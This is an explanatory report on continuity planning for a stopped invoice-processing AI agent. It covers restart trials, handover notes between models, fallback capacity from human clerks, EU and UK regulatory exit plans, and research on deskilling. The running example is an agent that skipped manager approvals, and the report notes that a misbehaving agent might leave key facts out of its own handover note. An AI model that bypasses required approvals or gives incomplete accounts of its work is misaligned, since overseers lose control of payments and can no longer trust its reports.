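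A restarted agent should get new credentials, because the old ones may survive in files, logs or checkpoints. Crabbox, a tool for running work on rented cloud machines, warns users that its checkpoints can contain credentials. Users can't delete checkpoints stored with Cloudflare, which expire 30 days after someone last restored them, so the only safe response is to replace any secret they may contain. Credentials that the harness supplies from outside the sandbox don't have this problem.

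If the company restarts the agent without changing its model, instructions, inputs or permissions, it should expect the same behaviour, as OpenAI saw when it restarted its tests too soon in July 2026. If the invoice company doesn't know by the evening why its agent stopped asking managers, it can still make the payment system require a manager's own approval.

A trial of the new agent has to run past the point where the old one went wrong. The old agent worked correctly for three hours before it began skipping approvals, so a trial of twelve invoices, which would take seven minutes, would be too short. The company could instead give the new agent the first 400 invoices from the previous night, with test copies of the ledger, the bank and the email system. That would take four hours and would catch a fault that appears whenever the context gets long.

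A one-night trial would probably miss a rare fault. If the agent misbehaves one night in 90, an unchanged agent would pass about 99% of the time. So after the trial, the company should start with small batches and hold the payments until someone has checked them.

One person should decide whether to restart the agent and put their name to the decision, after reviewing the reconciliation, the suspected cause, what has changed and the results of the trial. Preferably, this person isn't also responsible for clearing the backlog, because having 550 invoices waiting makes it tempting to accept a weak explanation. If they can't say what is different this time, the agent should stay off.

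### Handing the task to a different model

Sometimes the company has to restart the task with a different model because the supplier has withdrawn the old one, or chooses to because the old model may be why the agent was stopped. The new model may misread the old one's saved reasoning, so the company should give it a short handover note instead of the full context.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied what an agent should keep when it returns to a checkpoint. Their system keeps the goal, facts about how the environment works, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and an explanation of why the last one failed. It leaves out any description of the current state, since the restore may have made it false, and the agent has to check the current state for itself.

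On simulated science experiments, agents with both the restore and the notes completed 76.8% of the tasks, compared with 69.4% for the restore alone and 70.5% for notes alone. The same model worked before and after each restore, so these results don't show how well such notes work when one model writes them and another uses them. A note with these contents still seems a good starting point, because little in it depends on how one model reasons.

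For the 550 remaining invoices, the note would contain:

- the task and its rules, copied from the company's instructions and not from the old agent's version of them
- the status of every invoice, taken from the reconciliation
- useful facts the old agent found, such as a supplier that puts two invoices in one file, with the source so that the new agent can check them
- what went wrong, including when it began and what the company has changed since

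The wording of a checkpoint also needs care. Wu, Li and colleagues found 1,357 expressions whose meaning depended on the situation, such as "now", "current state" and "previous run", in the saved state of the agents they tested. A note that an invoice is "due tomorrow", for example, is wrong a day later. Specific dates, invoice numbers and file versions avoid this problem.

The harness has to update the note throughout the run, because a model that has been withdrawn, as Fable 5 was in June 2026, can no longer write a summary. If the old agent misbehaved, staff or a program should write the note, since the agent might leave out the most important part.

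The company should try the second model on the whole job before it has to rely on that model. The second model may use the tools differently or work more slowly. At 60 invoices an hour, the remaining 550 would take more than nine hours. The second model also needs the same small trial as a restarted agent, because instructions that work well for one model may not work for another.

The handover is easiest between two units of work. The new model can take any unstarted invoice, but if the old model stopped after making the ledger entry and before creating the payment order, a person should finish that invoice.

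## Keeping enough people to take over the work

A replacement agent may not be ready on the day the old one stops. The trial alone takes four hours, finding the cause of the problem can take longer, and a supplier may withdraw a model for weeks. Until the replacement is ready, the company needs a fallback, meaning people, procedures or simpler systems that take over the work. People are much slower than an agent, so the company has to work out beforehand how much of the work they can do and how much can wait.

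### How much four clerks can do

Suppose a clerk processes eight invoices an hour. The 550 untouched invoices then take 550 / 8 = 68.75 clerk-hours.

The company also wants a person to review the 350 invoices the agent handled after 23:00. A program has already compared them with the approval and bank records, but it can't easily detect whether the agent charged a cost to the wrong budget or accepted an invoice for goods that never arrived. At 20 invoices an hour, this review adds 350 / 20 = 17.5 hours.

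The total is 86.25 clerk-hours. Four clerks working eight hours a day provide 32, so they need 2.7 days.

The order in which the clerks process the invoices matters more than the total number. If 110 of the 550 invoices are due that day, the four clerks can finish those in 3.4 hours, or by about 12:30 if they start at 09:00. The 06:00 bank payment run has already gone, so they have to use urgent payments. Nobody can cancel these, so a second person should check each one.

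These figures are probably optimistic. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten heavy users of AI chatbots in South Korea, six of them students, were asked to work without AI for four days. They often underestimated how long their tasks would take. If the clerks manage six invoices an hour instead of eight, the urgent ones take 4.6 hours and the whole job takes 3.4 days. The clerks' speed depends partly on how recently they last did the work. The company also shouldn't count anyone who has been awake since the 02:00 alert.

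The calculation so far leaves out new invoices. If another 1,200 arrive every evening, replacing the agent takes 150 clerk-hours a day, or 19 full-time clerks. Few companies would keep 19 people ready for an agent that fails once every 90 days, since they presumably bought it to save that labour. Four clerks can process 256 invoices a day, about a fifth of the new ones.

### A minimum service that runs out

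The company therefore needs to define a minimum service, the least work that has to continue to avoid serious harm. For invoices, a reasonable minimum is to pay each supplier by the due date. Among invoices due on the same day, the clerks should start with suppliers who would stop delivering something the company needs and small firms that can't wait for their money. The review of the 350 can wait a day or two, but not much longer, because money paid by mistake gets harder to recover. The routine emails to suppliers can stop altogether.

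People will make such choices anyway if nobody makes them in advance. Participants in the study by Oh and colleagues put off some tasks, gave up others and accepted lower quality. One decided that her emails to her professor didn't need perfect English. That does no harm, but a clerk under pressure might stop checking suppliers' account numbers. The description of the minimum service should therefore list the checks that nobody may skip.

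Work that can wait today becomes urgent later. Suppose a fifth of each night's invoices are due on each of the next five working days, and the 550 left over from the stopped run are split the same way.

| Working day | Invoices due so far | Most that four clerks can have processed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 256 |
| 2 | 460 | 512 |
| 3 | 1,050 | 768 |

If the clerks leave the review until later, they keep up for two days and fall behind on the third. By then the company needs more clerks, another system, or suppliers who agree to wait. A plan for a minimum service should always include an estimate of how long the service can last.

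A long outage also leaves a backlog for the agent to clear when it returns. Fable 5 was unavailable for 12 working days in June 2026. In an outage that long, the company would receive 14,400 new invoices and its clerks could process at most 3,072, leaving more than 11,000. The agent needs 12 hours a day for new invoices, so even if it worked around the clock, it would take over nine days to catch up.

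### What the clerks need besides time

Four clerks who arrive at 09:00 can't do much if they can't log in. Companies routinely close unused accounts, so they are likely to close one that a clerk hasn't used since the agent arrived. The company could keep emergency accounts with the right permissions, which a supervisor could open for a few days at a time. The system would log their use.

The clerks also need instructions that describe the current process. If someone has changed the agent's prompt 30 times since a person last processed an invoice, the old manual is wrong in ways nobody has written down. The simplest solution is to keep one set of plain-language rules for the clerks and build the agent's instructions from them.

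Some tools may now be available only in the agent's workspace. For example, if the script that converts scanned invoices into text runs only in the agent's sandbox, the clerks have to type everything themselves, and eight an hour becomes unrealistic. Notes about awkward suppliers may exist only in the agent's memory. The company should keep the script and the notes where people can reach them, and export a list of open invoices every evening.

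Somebody also has to be allowed to start the fallback. *Why a supply-chain backup plan can fail when disruption strikes* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,400 managers by the standards organisation BSI. Only 27% said they could act on the same day as a disruption, and 44% said slow or unclear approvals had prevented decisions. The survey covered supply chains and relied on managers' own judgement, but approvals could easily cause the same problem when an AI agent is stopped. The person on duty should be able to call in the clerks, approve overtime and switch to a second supplier without waiting for a meeting.

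Finally, the clerks need a handover note. A new model can read the status of 1,200 invoices, but a person needs one page that covers:

- what to do first, and by what time
- what to leave alone and who is dealing with it, such as the payments that managers are reviewing and the two that the bank hasn't confirmed
- which records are out of date
- who can approve payments today, and who stands in for them
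- when the next update will come

The status list can be a spreadsheet attached to the note. The staff who did the reconciliation should write the note, since they know which of the agent's records were wrong.

The attachment should also include useful methods. In Willison's *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Claude Opus took over a programming session from Fable 5 and continued with Fable's methods because it had the full transcript. Willison then asked Opus to write down every trick used, with code examples he could run, and found the result "invaluable" for working out what had happened. A harness could prompt the agent for such a list regularly during a run, while the agent is still available. Someone should test the listed steps before anyone relies on them.

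### Hospitals and Italian programmers

Hospitals have long had to cope with sudden system failures. When their electronic records fail, staff switch to paper forms and phone calls, and many hospitals keep a read-only copy of the records on separate computers.

In 2018 Larsen, Fong, Wernz and Ratwani published an analysis of 76 patient safety reports linked to such failures. About half concerned laboratory orders and results, and common problems included mixing up patients and failing to pass on information. In 46% of the reports, staff hadn't followed the procedure for working without the system, or there wasn't one. Only 28% described staff following the procedure successfully. Staff file these reports when something goes wrong, so the true success rate is probably higher. But the reports suggest that work is most at risk when it passes between people, as when a clerk at the invoice company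 sends an invoice to a manager for approval.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, and OpenAI restored access in late April, which provided a test of losing an AI tool. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the first four working days of the block, using data on more than 36,000 people. Experienced programmers' overall output didn't change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce any output on the first two days, perhaps because they no longer had to correct ChatGPT's mistakes.

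*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 6.4% during Italy's ChatGPT ban and then returned to its earlier level. It replaced the study's first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which reported that output fell by about half for two working days.

These effects are small, but Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude or Bard, or reach ChatGPT through a VPN. They also still did most of the programming themselves. Other workers seem to keep some of the benefit of an AI assistant when it fails. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support staff who had used an assistant for several months kept their faster pace during outages. An agent that does the whole job leaves no such benefit, because nobody has practised alongside it.

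### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the closest real case to what designers must plan for. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty and chief technology officer of Accenture, said almost nobody had taken the possibility of a US cut-off seriously, and that there was no ready alternative "sitting in a drawer" (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*).

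The cutoff affected people differently depending on how they used the models. According to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, while new sessions in Anthropic's own products used the customer's default model or Opus 4.8. Someone using those products directly could therefore start again within minutes. Customers' own software got an error each time it called Fable 5, and customers had to switch it to another model. The cutoff came late on a Friday evening in the eastern United States, already Saturday in Europe, so a workflow that nobody watched at weekends could have stopped for two days.

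*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) measured how programmers coped with the suspension. It compared pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during the three days before the suspension and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. In the first group, 82% of sampled pull requests named Fable 5 before the suspension. During it, under 1% named Fable 5 and 75% named Opus 4.8.

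These developers' work barely suffered. Counting all their pull requests, they opened 4.8 a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it ended. The share of pull requests accepted within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had access to Fable 5, and the difference could have been chance.

That is good evidence that a slightly weaker model can be an adequate fallback for people who supervise it, but weaker evidence about unattended workflows. The developers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so they had little time to become dependent on it. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, so acceptance shows only that the developer was satisfied with the code.

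Few accounts describe how users kept their work going, apart from the record of Notion's switch to Opus 4.8. Most published reports cover people's reactions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among security companies that had been using Mythos to look for flaws. More than a hundred executives wrote to the US government asking it to lift the ban. These reports don't show how long a payments or customer-service workflow was down, or whether people took over.

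When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a stricter safety filter, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. McCann (2026) warned in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that some business accounts would need to buy usage credits to use the model. In the two weeks after access returned, only 27% of the pull requests in Hua's sample named Fable 5. A company should treat a returning model as a new one and try it on a small batch first.

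### A simpler program, a second model, or both

Besides clerks, the company could keep as a fallback a simple program with fixed rules or a model from another supplier.

| Fallback | Strength | Weakness | What can take it down along with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | They can handle unusual cases and phone a supplier | Each clerk processes about eight invoices an hour | A failure of the ledger, the bank connection or the login system |
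| Program with fixed rules | It is fast and predictable on routine work | It has to pass anything unusual to people | Wrong data in the ledger, or a fault in the machines it shares with the agent |
| Second supplier's model | It can replace most of the agent's capacity | It needs its own trial and may work more slowly | Hidden text in an invoice, a shared cloud provider, or a fault in the harness |

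The program could pay only the invoices whose supplier, amount and account number match both an order and a delivery record. If half the invoices match, the clerks have half as many to process, and in the example they keep up for four days instead of two.

Such a program has the advantage of not needing a model. Wu compiled a registry of AI service failures from January 2025 to October 2026. It includes 709 disruptions of between one hour and a day at 17 model suppliers, or about two a month for each. Wu then looked at automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain, where traders write new programs with help from AI and leave them running. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, about a third fewer traders than usual released a new program, but the programs already running traded as normal.

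However, the program will leave more work for people. *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (Peng, Swiatek and colleagues, 2024) compared a GPT-based support bot with an older one that followed a flowchart of keywords. The share of cases passed to people was 9.2 percentage points lower with the GPT-based bot. Going back to the old bot would therefore send staff about 92 more of every 1,000 enquiries when they are busiest.

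Simple rules can also give different results from the system they replace. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes trading agents whose software couldn't carry out their normal selling rules from 13 to 25 August, after a deliberate change to its settings. Simpler routines, which compared the system's records with the exchange's, closed 30 positions instead, but not when the agents' rules would have closed them. One agent's summed returns were +9.9 percentage points with the affected trades and −4.7 without them. Someone should mark everything the fallback does so that people can review it separately.

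A second model is the only one of these fallbacks that can last for weeks. At 60 invoices an hour, it could process 1,440 a day, enough for the 1,200 new ones and 240 from the backlog. But it would take days to bring into use unless the company already had an account, a tested set of instructions and enough capacity. Having several suppliers doesn't mean that each one is ready to take over. In Marchandon's *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, Siemens, Renault, Orange and the software company ChapsVision told Reuters that they use models from several suppliers, but Renault said it wasn't yet using one of them, DeepSeek, in a meaningful way.

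A backup model may run short of capacity when other customers switch to it at the same time. Hua points out that the move from Fable 5 could have slowed Opus 4.8 or changed its usage limits. Both models come from Anthropic, so Opus 4.8 wouldn't have helped a customer whose whole account was suspended. An open-weight model, which a company can download and run on its own servers, avoids both problems, but the company has to pay for the servers and accept that the model may do some tasks less well.

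Access can also depend on a user's nationality. The June directive applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, so a supplier able to check its users' nationality might have cut off only part of a team. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of their AI users. It would be enough for a fallback team to include some people who can work without any AI model.

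For invoices, using all three is probably best. The program starts on the routine half at once, the clerks handle any unusual invoices that are due, and the second model goes through its trial during the two to four days that the clerks can keep up.

### What financial regulators require

Banks and insurers in the EU have to make such plans by law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most financial companies since 17 January 2025, and Article 28 requires an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. A model that a bank rents over the internet would probably count as such a service, and an agent that processes customers' payments would probably support such a function.

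The strategy has to allow for the supplier failing, its service getting worse, or the contract ending. The company must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming the service to its clients. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. It also needs contingency measures to keep the business running in the meantime. The company must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically.

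For an agent, the data to move includes its instructions, logs, saved notes and test cases. The company should keep copies of these outside the supplier's systems, because it may not be able to fetch them after a cut-off.

DORA also requires contracts for these services to include a transition period, when the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves away. This would help in a commercial dispute or a planned closure, but it would have helped little in June 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw the models on the evening the order arrived. An exit plan for an AI model therefore has to work without notice.

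British regulators require banks and insurers to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption the service can suffer before it causes intolerable harm to customers or markets. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within those tolerances in severe but plausible circumstances.

Neither set of rules specifies how many people a company must keep. A bank with the invoice company's numbers would have to work that out from how much delay in payments it could tolerate. If it could tolerate one day of late payments, four clerks and a simple program would give it about five days to get a second model working.

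## Whether people can still do the work

The five-day estimate depends on each clerk still processing eight invoices an hour. The company probably measured that rate when clerks did all the work. If the agent has handled every invoice for a year or two since then, the clerks may have to look up account codes they once knew by heart. Suppose they now process five an hour.

| | Eight an hour | Five an hour |
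|---|---|---|
| Processing the 550 untouched invoices | 68.75 clerk-hours | 110 clerk-hours |
| Reviewing the 350 suspect ones | 17.5 clerk-hours | 17.5 clerk-hours |
| Total | 86.25 clerk-hours | 127.5 clerk-hours |
| Time for four clerks | 2.7 days | 4.0 days |
| Urgent invoices finished by | about 12:30 | 14:30 |
| Days the clerks can keep up | 2 | 1 |
| Days they can keep up if a simple program does half | 4 | 2 |

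The last two rows matter most because the company planned to try out a second model while the clerks kept up. It now has one or two days to do that instead of two to four. The bank that could tolerate a day's delay would have three days instead of five.

Five an hour is a guess, and the company could measure the real rate by timing a few clerks for a morning. Research on pilots, doctors, programmers and accountants helps explain why the rate might fall and what else might go wrong.

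### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument is in the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. When a machine takes over the easy work, it also removes the practice that people need for the hard work. Operators usually have to step in when something has gone wrong, and they are likely to be less skilled and busier at a time when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

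Bainbridge's argument covers three problems. People's skills fade when they don't use them. Newcomers who have only watched the machine never learn the skills. Someone who hasn't been following the work doesn't know its current state when they take over, however skilled they are. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. The invoice company is in the same position while it still has clerks who did the work before the agent.

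Watching the machine doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events beyond about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An employee who watched the invoice agent's dashboard all night would probably do no better.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper whose argument is based on other people's studies, many of them on physical control tasks. Later research has tested parts of that argument, with mixed results.

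### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, studied how prolonged use of automation affects pilots. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised.

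The pilots had much more trouble with the mental tasks. According to the summary by Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, pilots failed to keep track of the aircraft's position and their next task, make planned changes to the route, and recognise and handle instrument failures. Wider research on skill decay has also found larger losses on tasks that demand more thought and less physical skill.

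A clerk who returns to invoices after a year will therefore probably remember how to enter one. The clerk may find it harder to notice that a delivery record doesn't match the order, or to remember that a partial delivery needs a second check. If clerks are like the pilots, the company should worry about mistakes at least as much as speed. But a study of 16 pilots can't establish how quickly such skills fade or how much practice would preserve them.

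### The dispute over colonoscopy

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how well doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it.

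Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the tool was on, so doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 that the same 19 doctors did without AI in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

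But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for people on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, so the doctors may have been busier and the patients different. The fall was also largest at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates. Some of that could be chance, since an unusually good three months is usually followed by more ordinary ones. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they acknowledge that an observational study can't rule out other causes.

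Another of their figures makes a change in patients more plausible. In the second period the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first, though after adjustment the difference was small enough to be chance. If the difference was real and the tool helps at all, either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find or the doctors had got worse even with help. Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that the doctors' unaided skill declined. They add that such a decline could make AI look better than it is in trials that compare it with the same doctors working unaided.

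In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation. When a tool reliably does one part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel lining. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. The Polish study's researchers replied to these and other critics that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real.

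A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
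|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the AI tool was removed differed significantly from its results before the tool was introduced. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the tool, but after adjusting for differences between individual doctors, almost none of that gain remained without it.

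This result is reassuring, with some reservations. The AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may have relied on it little and had little to lose. The trial's margin of error also allows for a fall in their rate from 28% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be good news for hospitals but less helpful for an agent workflow, where people have to take over on the first day. A bad first week might not show up in the Norwegian averages, which cover months of work without AI.

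A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, compared more than 4,700 matched examinations over three years and found no decline in those done without AI. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes this result but notes that the study covered one centre and its team included the AI system's developers. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could mask a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review published in October, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

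Lasting harm to experienced doctors therefore looks doubtful, at least for this kind of tool. A temporary drop in attention is still quite possible.

### What beginners don't learn

There is stronger evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill in the first place, because some of it comes from randomised experiments. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done through Anthropic's fellowship programme, recruited 52 programmers to use Trio, a library of ready-made code new to all of them. Half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone worked on two tasks for up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

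The group with AI averaged about four points less on the 27-point quiz, which the paper reports as a 17% reduction. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill they would most need to check an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. The group with AI wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

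Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four participants who had it write everything finished fastest but averaged under 40%. Those who gradually handed over the work or kept asking it to fix their code also averaged under 40%. People who asked it to explain concepts, or who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 65% or more. Each group had only two to seven members. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have been the ones who asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would know a month later.

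For the invoice company, the risk lies with new staff. An employee who joined after the agent arrived may have spent two years approving its work without ever processing an invoice from start to finish. A refresher course would be the wrong remedy because that person never learned the process.

### Accountants without their software

Both kinds of loss can build up at a workplace without anyone noticing. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a firm that stopped using its software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things such as buildings and machines. The software had seemed to work well. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, the firm dropped it during a reorganisation, assuming its fixed-asset accountants could do the work without it. They couldn't, and this caused major problems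 for clients.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later paper by the same researchers, explains how the firm got there. As the firm relied more on the software, both the accountants and the organisation became complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, to maintaining their own competence, and to whether the results were right. This loss of skill can go unnoticed by both workers and managers. Macnamara and colleagues explain that even experts may miss it because they still do the job successfully every day with help, and have little reason to wonder how they would do alone.

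This case is the most similar to the invoice company, because the software did a whole office task and management assumed the fallback would work. But it involves only one firm, its software wasn't an AI agent, and the published summaries don't include a measure of how well the accountants had done the work before. It is still a good reason to test the clerks instead of asking them whether they remember the job.

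### Catching up with the current situation

Even a fully practised clerk who arrives at 09:00 doesn't know which suppliers are angry, which payments are on hold, or why. Bainbridge described how plant operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. By the time they took over, they had worked out what was likely to happen next and what they might do about it. Someone who has to act immediately has to decide with very little information.

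Pilots may not get that half hour. In *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022) describe the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The automatic system handed control to the crew shortly after it detected faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled over the Atlantic. The accident report listed a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude as a contributing cause. The crew had to work out what was happening while flying in a way they hadn't practised.

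Veitch and colleagues also interviewed five navigators on two partly automated Norwegian ferries and nine people who design or study such systems. The navigators saw themselves as a backup that took control when needed. The designers mostly pictured controlled handovers and gave little weight to the skill and rules of thumb that navigators use in unplanned ones. A workflow designer can easily make the same mistake by writing a handover procedure that assumes the agent will stop at a convenient moment.

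People can also lose track of work they did themselves with an AI's help, and a person who takes over from an agent may never have seen its work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 people, those with ChatGPT averaged 89% on a programming task, compared with 69% for those without AI. Right afterwards, only 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. At a later test, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any of their code, compared with 4% of the others.

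In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers similarly said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do when they programmed with AI. They reported practically no change in how often they found and fixed bugs or solved hard problems on their own. These answers concern how their work felt, so they can't show whether the developers had become better or worse at it.

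The best remedy is to give people time to catch up. Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically when that is simple and cheap, so that people can study it without pressure. Pausing an invoice agent gives the staff that time. The four clerks can each spend half an hour reading the handover note and looking through a few open invoices, and the company loses only two hours of work. Stopping an agent that answers customers or controls machinery takes more preparation, because someone or something has to keep the service or machinery stable in the meantime.

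Bainbridge also warned about operators who are used to computer-generated displays and then lose them in an emergency. If the invoice agent writes the nightly summary that everyone reads, stopping the agent also stops the summary, so the staff need to know how to get the same information directly from the ledger and the bank.

### People who supervise and seldom do the task

Most of these studies tested people who still did much of the work themselves. The doctors moved the camera and looked at the screen, and many of the programmers wrote some of their own code. Someone who supervises an agent may go months without doing the task, so they could lose much more skill than the studies suggest. However, a supervisor who handles every unusual invoice may stay better at those than a clerk who used to process routine ones all day.

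*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it is hard to find out whether people can still do the work. Controlled learning studies mostly involve students and novices over short periods. Data on how people use AI at work covers mostly skilled staff but doesn't show what anyone is learning. Neither follows experienced people for a year after they hand a whole job to an agent, which is the evidence the invoice company would need.

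A designer can be fairly confident that people who let an AI do unfamiliar work learn less about it, at least in the short run. Lack of practice probably also harms judgement and the ability to keep track of a process more than it harms routine steps. The evidence doesn't show how much slower a clerk gets after a year, or how quickly the old speed returns. If the clerks start at five invoices an hour and gain one an hour each day, they finish in 3.4 days instead of 4.0.

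### Which countermeasures are worth paying for

Regular manual work is the most obvious way to keep people's skills from declining. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. Macnamara and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that pilots periodically use their manual skills on most flights. The airline association IATA also advises regular practice. These recommendations rest more on accidents and evidence of declining skills than on trials comparing different amounts of practice.

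In the second period of the Polish study, the doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, far more manual work than a company would give its clerks. If AI did cause the fall in detection, frequent practice didn't prevent it. One possible reason is that a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Bainbridge argued that people build up working knowledge only by using it and finding out how well it worked. Clerks should therefore practice on invoices with a known answer, or have a colleague check their work the same day.

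The agent also has to be unavailable during practice. In the first trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. A clerk with a queue to clear would be just as tempted. Some people may welcome the practice, though. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present.

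Rotation spreads the practice over more people, which helps the company cope when someone is on holiday or resigns. But each person gets less practice. If eight clerks share the hours meant for four, each gets half as much. None of the studies described here tested rotation. It makes most sense for staff who joined after the agent was introduced. They should first spend a few weeks processing invoices by hand, since occasional turns can maintain a skill but probably won't build one.

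Simulators let people practise rare problems. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach how a process behaves, and that only fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. Processing invoices doesn't require fast reactions, so test copies of the ledger and the bank system are enough. A trainer can plant a duplicate payment or a changed account number without telling the clerk. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. For a clerk, that might mean using the bank's records to work out what has happened to a payment when the ledger is wrong.

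Refresher courses are the weakest option if they consist of talks and manuals. Bainbridge doubted that people would understand or remember much classroom teaching without practical exercises. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. A short course is still useful for telling clerks what has changed since they last did the job, such as a new approval limit.

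Another approach is to have people work out their own answer before they see the AI's. In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) propose that trainee surgeons first make their own diagnosis and plan, then compare it with the AI's recommendation and explain any difference. Their article is an editorial with no new data, and the small groups in Shen and Tamkin's experiment provide only weak support. But the method takes little work if a company applies it to a sample. A manager at the invoice company could decide on one invoice in 20 before seeing what the agent proposed. The manager would get some practice, and the company would learn how often the manager and the agent disagree.

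If each of the four clerks processes invoices by hand for two hours a week, the practice takes 416 clerk-hours a year and covers about 1% of the company's invoices. If it keeps them at eight invoices an hour instead of five, it saves 41.25 clerk-hours each time the agent stops. With four stops a year, it saves 165 clerk-hours, so it takes more labour than it saves.

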